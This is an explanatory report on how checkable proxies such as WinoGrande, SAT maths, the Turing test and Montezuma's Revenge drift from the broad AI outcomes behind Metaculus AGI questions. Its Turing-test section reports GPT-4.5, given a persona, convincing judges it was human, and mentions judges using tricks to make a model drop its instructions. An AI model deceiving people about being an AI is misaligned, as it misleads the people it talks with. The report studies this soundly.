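# Drift between resolvable proxies and the AI outcomes forecasters care about

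## What a forecasting question measures and what its readers want to know

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a written rule for settling it. People give probabilities for the possible answers, and later a judge applies the rule and scores the forecasts. The website Metaculus collects such forecasts from thousands of people, and artificial intelligence is one of its main subjects.

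Readers of AI forecasts mostly want to know about broad outcomes, such as when machines will match human thinking in general or transform the economy. Nobody can settle questions worded that broadly, so forecasters answer questions about narrower events that a judge can check, such as a test score, a medal at a competition or the launch of a service. The checkable event serves as a proxy for the broad outcome, but one can happen without the other. An accurate forecast of the event can therefore still mislead anyone who reads it as a forecast of the broad outcome.

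### How a question works

A Metaculus question has a title, a background text and resolution criteria, but only the criteria determine how it resolves. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, and its administrators follow the text wherever they can, because two people who read the same question carefully should not be predicting different things.

Each question has an open date, when forecasting starts, and a close date, after which nobody can change a forecast. The resolution date is when the answer should be known, and is often a guess. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster gives one probability. On a "when" question, the forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates, and the site displays the median (the date with half the probability on either side) and the dates that bound the middle half of the probability.

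Journalists usually quote the community prediction, a median of the individual forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It can move because forecasters join or leave, even if none of them changes their mind. In a worked example from Metaculus, Alex forecasts 80% for all five days, Bailey forecasts 60% and withdraws after the third day, and Cedar joins on the second day with a forecast of 20%. The community prediction falls from 70% to 50%.

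A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Scoring them by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* offers as an example of a naive rule, is not proper. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely and reports a probability r expects to score 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r), or 0.2 + 0.6r. That is highest at r = 1, so this forecaster does best by exaggerating to 100%. The Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), is proper. With the same 80% belief, the expected penalty is 0.16 for reporting 80% and 0.20 for reporting 100%. But even a proper rule rewards honesty only about whether the question's criteria will be met, and forecasters get no credit for being right about the broad outcome behind them.

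When the time comes, an administrator resolves the question as Yes or No, as "Ambiguous" if the facts are unclear, or as "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the wording failed to cover them. Metaculus' policy, given in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, is to reject any question that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the work. That is enough time to look up a published score but far too little to establish whether a machine can do original physics.

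Even after a capable system exists, a question settles only when someone runs the test and publishes the result, and a judge accepts it. In this report, the resolution mechanism is everything besides the capability that must happen before the question settles.

### Construct, proxy and drift

Psychologists faced the same problem long before anyone ran polls on AI, since nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate and assume to show up in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that attribute. They imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. A researcher can use that correlation to predict sweating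 without deciding what the test measures. But if someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other explanations. The test may instead measure academic ambition, with ambitious students taking failure harder. To rule this out, a researcher checks that the scores rise with other signs of anxiety, such as acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, but not with signs of ambition, such as vocational aims.

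In forecasting, the construct is the broad outcome people have in mind when they ask a question, such as general intelligence or research ability. The proxy is the checkable event or score that the question uses in its place.

Many AI proxies are benchmarks, meaning sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and the evidence that benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure is patchy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% presented any evidence that the benchmark measured its target. A benchmark can fail to measure its target even when nobody cheats. The paper gives the example of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep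 the arithmetic easy. A good score on it would not predict how well a language model handles large numbers.

Researchers can also check a benchmark without agreeing on a definition of the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that if scores on one mathematics benchmark correlate no more strongly with scores on another than with scores on geography trivia, it is hard to justify the claim that either mathematics benchmark measures mathematical ability in particular. Both might just reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

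Drift is a change over time in how strongly the proxy indicates the construct. For example, a new training method might let systems pass a test without the wider ability that people needed to pass it. A pass would then be weaker evidence of that ability than it was when someone wrote the question.

The relation between a proxy and its outcome can also strengthen. Cronbach and Meehl used the thermometer to show how a measure can become more trusted than the standard people first judged it by. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch. But mercury gave more regular readings than touch did, physicists developed a theory of heat that explained why, and people now trust the thermometer over their hands. An AI test could in principle earn the same trust, but it would need a record of regular results and, preferably, something like a theory to explain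 them.

### Why platforms accept proxies

The standard explanation for not asking about the construct directly comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) described a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A rigorous question resolves within a set time and leaves no room for argument about who was right. A relevant question bears on something policymakers care about, such as the stability of the Eurozone. Rigorous questions tend to be about small things, and Tetlock granted that Spanish bond yields are weak evidence of whether the Eurozone will survive. Critics compare relying on such questions to a drunk looking for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see.

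Metaculus leans towards rigour. It tells question writers to imagine giving their question to a clairvoyant, who should be able to look into the future and say definitively whether the criteria came true. One of its examples of a question that does poorly on this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply, because even someone with a perfect view of the future would have to ask what counts as a goal.

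Popular terms for advanced AI have the same problem. "Artificial general intelligence" has no agreed test. "Transformative AI", in its original sense, means AI that brings about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so its arrival depends on how the world responds as well as on what the systems can do. If one year's systems would take ten years to cause such a change and the next year's would take one, it is unclear which of them were transformative. A milestone that sounds more demanding, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, is easier to define but probably comes too late to be useful, because most of the decisions a forecast could inform would already have been made. An ideal target would be concrete, easy to forecast, dependent only on the AI, and still something people care about, but nobody seems to have found one.

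Tetlock proposed asking clusters of small questions, each of which adds a little evidence on a big question. If the big question is whether China is becoming more aggressive, the small ones might cover naval clashes, fishing disputes and defence spending. The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that such events might each have a local cause and never add up to a more aggressive China. Tetlock conceded that they need not add up, and claimed only that the answers should shift the odds in the debate.

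Forecasters can estimate how much a small event shifts the odds of a big outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed comparing the outcome's probability if the event happens with its probability if it does not. In their illustration, world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 has a 45% chance if AI scores over 70% on a programming benchmark called APPS by 2030, and a 10% chance otherwise. In their contrasting example, the chance of such growth is 15% whether or not the Red Sox win the 2030 World Series, so the baseball question is useless as a proxy even though it is perfectly rigorous.

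Popular AI questions scored poorly when researchers applied this kind of test. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked eight highly skilled forecasters to estimate how much the answer to each of various questions would change their view on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The measure also accounted for how likely each event was, because a dramatic sign is of little use if it will almost certainly never appear. A question on human-machine intelligence parity scored 0.14% of the maximum possible value, and a well-known bet on the Turing test scored 0.27%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those the researchers had developed from interviews, mostly with AI experts, were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Eight people is a tiny sample, and extinction is an unusual construct to test against. The answer to a parity question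 might be much more informative about general intelligence. Still, the number of people forecasting a question is no guide to how much its answer reveals about anything else.

Even when a proxy is well defined, the public evidence can be too thin to support a forecast of it. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but ended up auditing the public evidence instead. Of the 62 AI systems in the audit, only seven had public figures for both the computing power used in training and the length of task they could complete half the time, as estimated by the research organisation METR. Any attempt to predict task length from training compute would therefore rest on seven data points.

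### From a forecast of the proxy to the construct

Let C be the construct arriving by some date, and Q the proxy event happening by the same date. The probability of the proxy then splits into two parts:

P(Q) = P(Q|C) P(C) + P(Q|not C) P(not C)

The vertical bar means "given". The first part covers futures in which both the construct and the proxy occur, and the second covers futures in which only the proxy occurs.

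Suppose, using invented numbers, that the construct has a 30% chance of arriving by the date, and that the proxy happens with probability 0.9 if the construct arrives and 0.2 if it does not. Out of 100 equally likely futures, the construct arrives in 30, and the proxy happens in 27 of those. The proxy also happens in 14 of the other 70. So the proxy's probability, P(Q), is 0.41, and someone who sees the proxy happen should give the construct a probability of 27/41, or about 0.66. This is a decent proxy, because seeing it happen more than doubles the probability of the construct.

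Now suppose that developers find a way to achieve the proxy without the construct, and P(Q|not C) rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The proxy now happens in 42 of the 70 futures without the construct. P(Q) rises to 0.69 and P(C|Q) falls to 27/69, or 0.39, while P(C) stays at 0.3.

A reader who sees only the published forecast can badly misjudge the chance of the construct. The forecast has risen from 41% to 69%. If the reader assumes the old link between the forecast and the construct still holds, they solve 0.69 = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) and get p = 0.70. They would conclude that the chance of the construct had risen from 30% to 70%, when the forecast rose because of a trick. The arithmetic is correct, but the link has changed. The reader can't detect this from the community prediction alone, because it is one number and the right-hand side of the formula has three unknowns.

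Metaculus has "conditional pairs", in which people forecast one event on the assumption that another does or does not happen. Both events must already be yes-or-no questions on the site with their own criteria, so the outcome readers care about can only be included as another proxy. Forecasters therefore can't use these pairs to estimate directly how that outcome depends on a proxy.

Good forecasters do think about the second term of the formula. Tetlock recalled a tournament question on whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some participants read it as a question about whether Israel had killed Arafat, decided it had not, and gave a low number. The best forecasters estimated P(Q|not C) by listing the other ways polonium could have got into the body, and they ended up on the higher side of "maybe".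 The investigators did find evidence of polonium, but that did not settle who, if anyone, had killed Arafat.

A proxy and its construct can diverge in two ways. The proxy can occur without the construct, as it does in 14 of the 100 invented futures before the shortcut and 42 after it. The construct can also occur without the proxy, which happens in 3 of the 100. This second error often comes from the resolution mechanism. Organisers may cancel the test, or a developer may have no interest in taking it. The criteria may also require several things at once, as both of the main Metaculus questions on general AI do, and a very capable system may lack one of them.

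Suppose, with the other original numbers unchanged, that the organisers become unreliable and P(Q|C) drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

| Invented case | P(C) | P(Q) | P(C\|Q) | P(C\|not Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original link | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Shortcut to the proxy | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Unreliable testing | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

The forecast falls to 29% and the construct looks further away, although its real chances have again not changed. The last column matters to anyone who is reassured when the proxy does not appear. Under the original link, if the proxy did not appear, there was only a 5% chance that the construct had arrived. With unreliable testing that chance is 21%, and the question could resolve No even though what its readers were worried about had already arrived.

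## The Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI and its four tests

On 18 January 2020, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, opened a question on the site under a title asking when the first "Artificial General Intelligence system" would be "devised, tested, and publicly known of". Old links to the question still contain that original wording. Metaculus has since softened the title to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* This is the weak question, because Metaculus also has a stricter one about the first "general" AI system.

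The new title changed how readers would interpret the forecast, even though a title has no effect on how a question resolves. Under the old title, a reader would reasonably have taken the median as a date for AGI, but success on a school exam and a video game is weak evidence of AGI.

Aguirre did have something broad in mind. In the background text he described the goal of AI research as a machine that can do the same general-purpose reasoning and problem-solving as a person. He pointed out that experts disagreed wildly about when this would happen, and he wanted forecasters to narrow the range. To settle the question, a system has to meet four criteria, given here as they stood in March 2023 under the title *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020):

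- It can dependably pass the kind of Turing test that would earn a program the Loebner Silver Prize.
- It can score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande or a comparable data set on which humans score at least 90%.
- It can score at the 75th percentile of that year's human students on the full mathematics section of a standard SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. The system gets only images of the exam pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams, though other mathematics problems are fine.
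- It can learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from visual inputs and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

Aguirre called all of these "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". That overstates how easy they are, since about three quarters of students who take the SAT score below the 75th percentile.

The same "unified" system must pass all four tests. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress and name objects while it plays the game. Aguirre added that he intended this requirement to rule out a bundle of specialised programs with a common front end, not to test introspection as an extra ability.

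The question can resolve through a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system could meet the criteria. If people disagree, Aguirre and two AI experts of his choosing vote. The resolution date is then the day someone first described the system and its capabilities in public, which may be well before the vote.

In the earlier formula's terms, Aguirre was betting that P(Q|not C) was low. A program might pass one of the tests with a trick, but a single program that passed all four would presumably have to be fairly general.

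### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, paired with a version that differs by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine the answer in either case, so people use their knowledge of how objects fit inside containers.

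The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test, which he thought rewarded evasion. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, warned of shortcuts that would spoil a schema. In one bad example, women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, and a program only needs to know that pills don't get pregnant to answer correctly. In another, a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, and a program can pick the racecar because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

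For a few years the test looked very hard. At a contest in New York in 2016, the best program got 58% of the first-round problems right, short of the 90% required for the $25,000 prize.

Language models then offered a much simpler approach. *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and used a language model to compare the probabilities of the resulting sentences. If "the trophy is too big" is more probable in context than "the suitcase is too big", the answer is the trophy. This method scored about 64%. By the end of 2019, a fine-tuned version of Facebook's RoBERTa language model had reached 90% on the original schemas.

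AI systems had already beaten the original challenge before Aguirre opened his question, which is presumably why he asked for a "robust version". WinoGrande was the obvious candidate. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built it by paying online workers to write about 44,000 problems. They then trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and removed the problems that the classifiers got right too often, on the theory that these contained word patterns that gave away the answer. People scored 94% on the remaining problems, and the best model scored 79%.

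That gap closed more slowly than people tend to remember. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 78% on WinoGrande in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, still below the required 90%. In February 2026, according to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick listed several of the question's benchmarks as already met and credited GPT-3 among other models. The credit was presumably for the Winograd test, since GPT-3 couldn't read images and so can't have passed the SAT test or played the game. If so, it's wrong under the question's criteria, though the best models of 2026 very likely reach 90%.

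RoBERTa is the best evidence that passing the Winograd test did not show general ability. It reached 90% on the original schemas but could not hold a conversation or write a paragraph. Someone in 2012 who heard that a machine had reached that score would have pictured something far more capable.

*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined how much of the progress was real. It gave a model credit only for solving both twins of a pair, since a model that picks "trophy" both times has not understood either sentence. Under this rule, popular language models with no special training on schemas did no better than chance. The paper attributed most of the apparent progress to such training. This result applies to the models of the time and is little evidence about those of 2026.

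In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, including Levesque's original co-authors, accepted that machines had beaten the test but did not conclude that machines had acquired common sense. They called the test a "surrogate" for an ability that researchers could not measure directly. It stopped being a good surrogate when systems learned to pass it by other means. This is drift as the previous section uses the term, and it happened within about eight years of Levesque's proposal.

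### The SAT

The SAT is a US college admission exam whose mathematics section covers algebra, data analysis and some geometry. Computers can easily solve these problems once they are written as equations, but in 2020 it was hard for them to get the equations from a printed page.

An earlier system, GeoS, shows how much work that took. Seo, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2015) built it to answer SAT geometry questions from the text and the diagram. It translated the text into logical statements, located the lines and circles in the diagram, matched the two, and searched for values that satisfied all the statements at once. It got 49% of official questions right. To reach the 75th percentile on the whole section, a system would have needed to combine vision, reading and mathematics. Aguirre limited the number of training exams to stop developers from training it heavily on past exams.

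GPT-4 reached the SAT math threshold in March 2023. OpenAI reported a score of 700 out of 800, at about the 89th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 590, ten points below the 2016 threshold of 600.

Two details of the criterion keep this from being a clean pass. The first is minor. The Metaculus question requires images of the exam pages, but OpenAI gave GPT-4 most of the exam as text and added images only where an exam question needed them. Later models read page images without trouble, so anyone making a serious attempt could fix this quickly.

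The training-data limit is a much bigger problem. The College Board, which runs the SAT, put full practice exams online for anyone to download, and commercial test-preparation sites have plenty of similar material. Training data drawn from a large part of the public web very likely includes more than ten SAT exams. OpenAI did not disclose what was in GPT-4's training data, but it acknowledged that the data included some questions from the exams it used to test the model. It therefore scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower result.

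The limit was still in the criteria the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Read strictly, it could disqualify practically every large language model, regardless of whether the model can do the mathematics. A sensible judge would ask whether the score depends on memorised answers, which a fresh exam would show. But the criteria don't specify that approach, so a forecaster has to guess which reading would be used to resolve the question.

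Even so, GPT-4's result is closer to what Aguirre was hoping for than RoBERTa's was, because its mathematics score was one sign of a fairly broad ability to answer written questions. OpenAI did not build GPT-4 specifically for the SAT, and the same model also took law and biology exams and could explain its working in ordinary language.

GPT-4's exam score was weaker evidence of abilities the exam didn't test. Unlike GPT-4, a student who scores 700 can be trusted to do many things that aren't on the exam, such as keeping track of a simple task for a week. Researchers call a system's capabilities "jagged" when they are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Exam percentiles compare a machine with students, but the machine may lack the other abilities that students with the same score have.

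### The Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The American businessman Hugh Loebner turned it into an annual contest, first held in 1991, with a $100,000 grand prize. Each year the most human-like program won a bronze medal, regardless of its quality. The silver medal was for a program that judges could not tell from a human in text conversation, and no program ever won it. *It's That Time of Year Again* (Stern, 2005) reports that the $25,000 silver prize could in theory have been won at the fifteenth contest.

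Researchers mostly had a low opinion of the contest. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1993) argued that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful result. Conversations in the first contest had to stick to a topic, and the winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", which made nonsense acceptable. Half of the ten judges took it for a person. The approach was common enough that Hutchens, who entered the 1996 contest, later wrote *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997).

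The weak question has a problem because the prize no longer exists. According to the forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, the last traditional contest took place in 2018, and the organisers ran a very different version without judges in 2019 before stopping. Metaculus resolved a separate question about when the contest would award a silver medal as Ambiguous. The weak question avoided that outcome because it asks only for a test "of the type" that would win, but somebody now has to decide what that type is.

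In the later contests, each judge talked with a person and a program side by side for about 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. That is a reasonable standard for judging newer results.

The best-known newer result comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego. In early 2025 they recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each judge spent five minutes chatting on a split screen, with a human on one side and an AI on the other, and then said which was the human. Random guessing would mistake the AI for the human half the time. They tested GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's statements into questions.

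| System in the 2025 study | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona instructed the model to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5 failed without the persona, but with it the model was more convincing than the real humans, whom judges picked only 27% of the time.

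This is a real pass of a Turing test, in a preregistered study with random assignment. Turing had written of an average judge and five minutes of questioning. In the comments on a forum post that shares the study's title, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, one reader was surprised that Turing's terms were so lenient and conceded that machines had now met them.

It's much less clear that the result would have won silver. The judges had about a fifth of the time, and a typical game lasted only eight messages. Most judges made small talk, asking about hobbies or what the other side had done that day, which a model with a persona does well. The judges who did best said something bizarre or tried known tricks for getting a language model to drop its instructions, but few did either. Nearly a quarter of the judges picked ELIZA over a living person as the human, which is a reason to doubt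 their judgment.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that the Loebner test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which someone, a skilled judge with 25 minutes, tries to make the machine fail. WinoGrande problems stay the same after models learn to solve them, but a judge who discovers that models struggle with some odd kind of puzzle can use it again and tell the other judges. An adversarial test should therefore drift less than a fixed one, provided the judges keep learning.

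Forecasters seem to have distinguished the short test from the long one. Before the study came out, 791 of them gave a 60% chance on Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* But in October 2025, months after the study, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was still May 2029. However, on *AGI When?*, a prediction market whose test lasts at least two hours, one trader took the GPT-4.5 result as strong evidence that machines could already pass the full version or would very soon, and bet accordingly.

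People also disagree about what passing the Turing test would mean. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who think language models have passed and are therefore intelligent, people who think they have passed but are not intelligent, and people who deny that they have passed. Jones and Bergen described the test more narrowly, as a measure of whether a machine can make people believe it is a person. The persona result fits that description well, because the instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without making it any smarter.

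### Montezuma's Revenge

The fourth test is a 1984 platform game in which the player guides an explorer through a pyramid, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding falls. The first level has 24 rooms.

Game-playing programs of the 2010s mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and does more of those that raise the score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores nothing until it has climbed down a ladder, crossed a rope, got past a rolling skull and reached a key. Most random moves end in death, and a researcher explained to Scientific American that a program that keeps dying at random in the first level never gets to explore the second. DeepMind's 2015 system learned to play dozens of Atari games, many of them better than a human tester, but it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

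An Atari joystick and button allow 18 inputs. If only one sequence of ten inputs led to the key, random play would reach the key about once in 3.6 trillion tries. The real game doesn't require one exact sequence, but reaching the key takes far more than ten inputs.

One way around this is to start near the end. In OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration*, the program began from a saved moment late in a human player's run, just before a reward. Once it could collect that reward, OpenAI moved the starting point slightly earlier, and repeated this until the program started from the beginning. In the toy example, learning one input at a time takes about 18 tries for each, or 180 in all. The learning time grows in proportion to the length of the sequence instead of exponentially, but the method needs a human demonstration.

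Go-Explore, from Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) at Uber, needed no human demonstration. It kept an archive of places it had been, each represented by a tiny, blurred version of the screen. It would pick a place, restore the game state saved there, and try random moves, adding anything new to the archive. Once it had found a good route, a second phase trained a network to follow it reliably, using the same backwards method as OpenAI. The average score was over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best. With some hand-coded knowledge about the game, its best run reached nearly 18 million, beyond the human world record.

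The saved states are a problem because restoring one removes the need to return reliably to a distant room before exploring further. An Atari console has no save button, so a person who falls into a pit has to start again and walk back. The weak question allows only "standard controls", which seems to exclude restoring saved states. In *First return, then explore* (2021), the same team presented a version that learned to get back by playing.

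DeepMind published Agent57 two months after the weak question opened. It used bonus rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, rather than saved states. It trained a range of behaviours, from those heavily focused on exploration to those heavily focused on score, and learned which to use at each stage. It was the first system to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari test set, including Montezuma's Revenge.

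Both systems far exceeded the time limit. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so 100 hours comes to 21.6 million frames. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, to beat the human score on its slowest game, which was a skiing game. The method of Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI, which sometimes found all 24 rooms without demonstrations or saved states, used fewer frames but still typically trained on nearly two billion, about 90 times the limit.

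A program had already explored the whole first level before Aguirre wrote the question. He was asking for a program that could learn to do it quickly, from roughly as much experience as a person would need. That is a demanding test of general ability that brute-force practice could not satisfy.

These systems also failed the "unified" condition. Agent57 was one learning method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that learned Montezuma's Revenge could not play Pong or discuss a Winograd schema.

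### Was the game unfair?

By early 2025 a common view was that AI had passed the other three tests and only an old video game kept the question from resolving. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* states this view strongly, arguing that the question "seems resolved in spirit since 2020" because GPT-3 and Agent57 had each shown surprising generality. But those were two different systems, which the "unified" condition rules out. The essay also describes the Turing test as lasting two hours, which is a requirement of the stricter general question.

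The essay also describes its author's own experiment with Operator, OpenAI's first agent for using a computer through the screen. Operator could not see well enough to play Montezuma's Revenge, so the author made a simpler platform game with similar puzzles. Operator worked out what the hazards and the ladder were for, discovered how to use a badly explained grappling tool, and eventually won. But it needed help on the ladder, where it kept moving left and falling off, apparently because it couldn't see that it was going up, until the author told it to keep pressing the button.

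The essay concludes that Operator had met the original intention of the game criterion. That's hard to accept, because Aguirre asked for learning from visual input with standard controls, and Operator was bad at both. A person who can climb a ladder only when someone talks them through it has not learned the game, and this game was designed around Operator's weaknesses.

The episode supports the opposing argument, that the game kept the question demanding. Text on the web covers pronouns, school mathematics and small talk very thoroughly. A system trained on enough of it could pass most of the first three tests without being able to look at an unfamiliar screen and act on what it saw. At least one trader bet play money on No in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, giving the game and the unified-system requirement as their reasons. If Aguirre had left the game out, his question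 might well have resolved in 2025 in favour of a system that couldn't perform the game's basic actions, such as climbing a ladder.

In September 2026, Joey Krug, an investor who co-founded the prediction market Augur, ran OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra on Montezuma's Revenge. The model paused to reason as it played, and it had reached level 3 when the run was stopped. Reaching that level requires finishing the pyramid twice, which would have been a very surprising result for a general-purpose model in 2020. Krug nevertheless doubted that the run met the question's detailed criteria.

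One good reason for doubt is that the criterion counts "real-time play", and a player who can pause the game before every jump has an easier task than one who can't. But "the equivalent of" 100 hours could mean time on the game's own clock, in which case the pauses wouldn't count. Another reason is that the criterion requires all 24 rooms, and reaching level 3 doesn't show that the player entered them all, because a player can finish a level without entering every room.

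The system is also supposed to "learn" Montezuma's Revenge, but the game is over forty years old, and the web has many maps and walkthroughs of it. A model that has read them may know where the keys are before it sees the first screen. Aguirre limited how many SAT exams a system could train on but not how many guides to the game, probably because no game-playing program in 2020 could have read one. If Astra played from memory, its run is weaker evidence of the fast learning he wanted to test.

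Better evidence on that point comes from games that nobody had written guides to. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the same month as Krug's run, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard set-up, at a cost of about $26,000. With a set-up that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize warns against reading a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. The puzzles test learning from little experience, which was the purpose of the 100-hour limit, though they don't test reflexes. On this evidence, Astra has most of the ability that the game criterion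 was supposed to detect, whether or not Krug's run counts.

The Turing test is the more serious gap. AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence, but for Turing's it had only results from earlier GPT models, which don't necessarily apply to Astra. Training an assistant to be open about being an AI may even make it worse at passing as human, and OpenAI has little to gain from entering Astra in such a test. The popular scorecard that credits GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 with passing one test each has the same problem, because the question requires a single system that can pass all four tests.

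Metaculus still listed the weak question as open in the second half of 2026, and there is no sign that Krug's run settled it. The question could close without another test, because the criteria also accept a credible statement from the developer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came fairly close to making one in September when he said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." His statement doesn't meet the criteria because he didn't mention Winograd schemas, the SAT or the 24 rooms.

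## The stricter Metaculus question on general AI

Soon after the weak question opened, readers objected that its four tests fell well short of what people usually mean by AGI. In August 2020 Matthew Barnett, a forecaster and AI researcher, opened a second question with harder tests and a title that leaves out "weakly". This is the general question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market that mirrors it, reproduces the criteria. A single system has to:

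- Reliably pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test. The participants can send text, images and audio files, and the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine.
- Have general robotic capabilities, of the type that could assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, without human help. The system gets suitable robot hardware and human-readable instructions.
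- Score at least 75% on every task in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams, and at least 90% on average.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming problems, with one attempt at each.

Barnett kept Aguirre's "unified" requirement, and the question can resolve in much the same ways as the weak one, except that Barnett replaces Aguirre on the voting committee. A system needs to pass the Turing test only once and assemble only one model car.

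Forecasters can't have seen exactly this text on the first day, because MMLU came out in September 2020 and APPS in 2021. The wording has since changed again: the copies of the Metaculus page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* (February 2026) and *Metaculus AGI Question* (March 2026) require only the 90% average on MMLU, without the 75% minimum. Manifold's mirror is supposed to follow the Metaculus criteria but still shows the minimum, so its traders may be forecasting a harder question than the one that will settle their bets.

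### MMLU and APPS

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to virology, at levels from high school to professional exams. Barnett described his criteria as "completable by at least some humans", but it is doubtful that any one person could meet the MMLU criterion, since MMLU's creators estimated that specialists would average about 90% if each took only the exams in their own field.

AI systems at first improved on MMLU faster than forecasters expected. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* reports that the best score in June 2022 was 67.5%, well above the range that commissioned forecasters had given. After forecasters adjusted, a later question in the series, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, resolved at 86.4%, almost exactly the median forecast of 86.6%. OpenAI's o1 models passed 90% in 2024, so AI has met the requirement for average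 accuracy for about two years.

The 75% minimum for each subject is harder to meet because some of the test questions contain errors. In 2024 a team led by Aryo Gema at the University of Edinburgh checked samples of MMLU questions by hand and found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 57% of the virology ones. A model that knew virology perfectly would therefore still lose marks. Dropping the minimum would solve this, but a system with a real weakness could then pass, since it could score 40% in one subject and 91% in the other 56 and still average 90%.

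APPS collects introductory, interview and competition-level problems from programming websites. A program counts as correct only if it gives the right output on every test case for a problem.

Progress here was also uneven. In a Metaculus question from 2022, forecasters predicted the best first-attempt score on the easiest level. One part resolved at 7.08%, below the median forecast of 11.9%, and a later part resolved at 54.5%, above the median of 42.5%. The last part was due to resolve at the end of 2025 but was still unresolved in June 2026.

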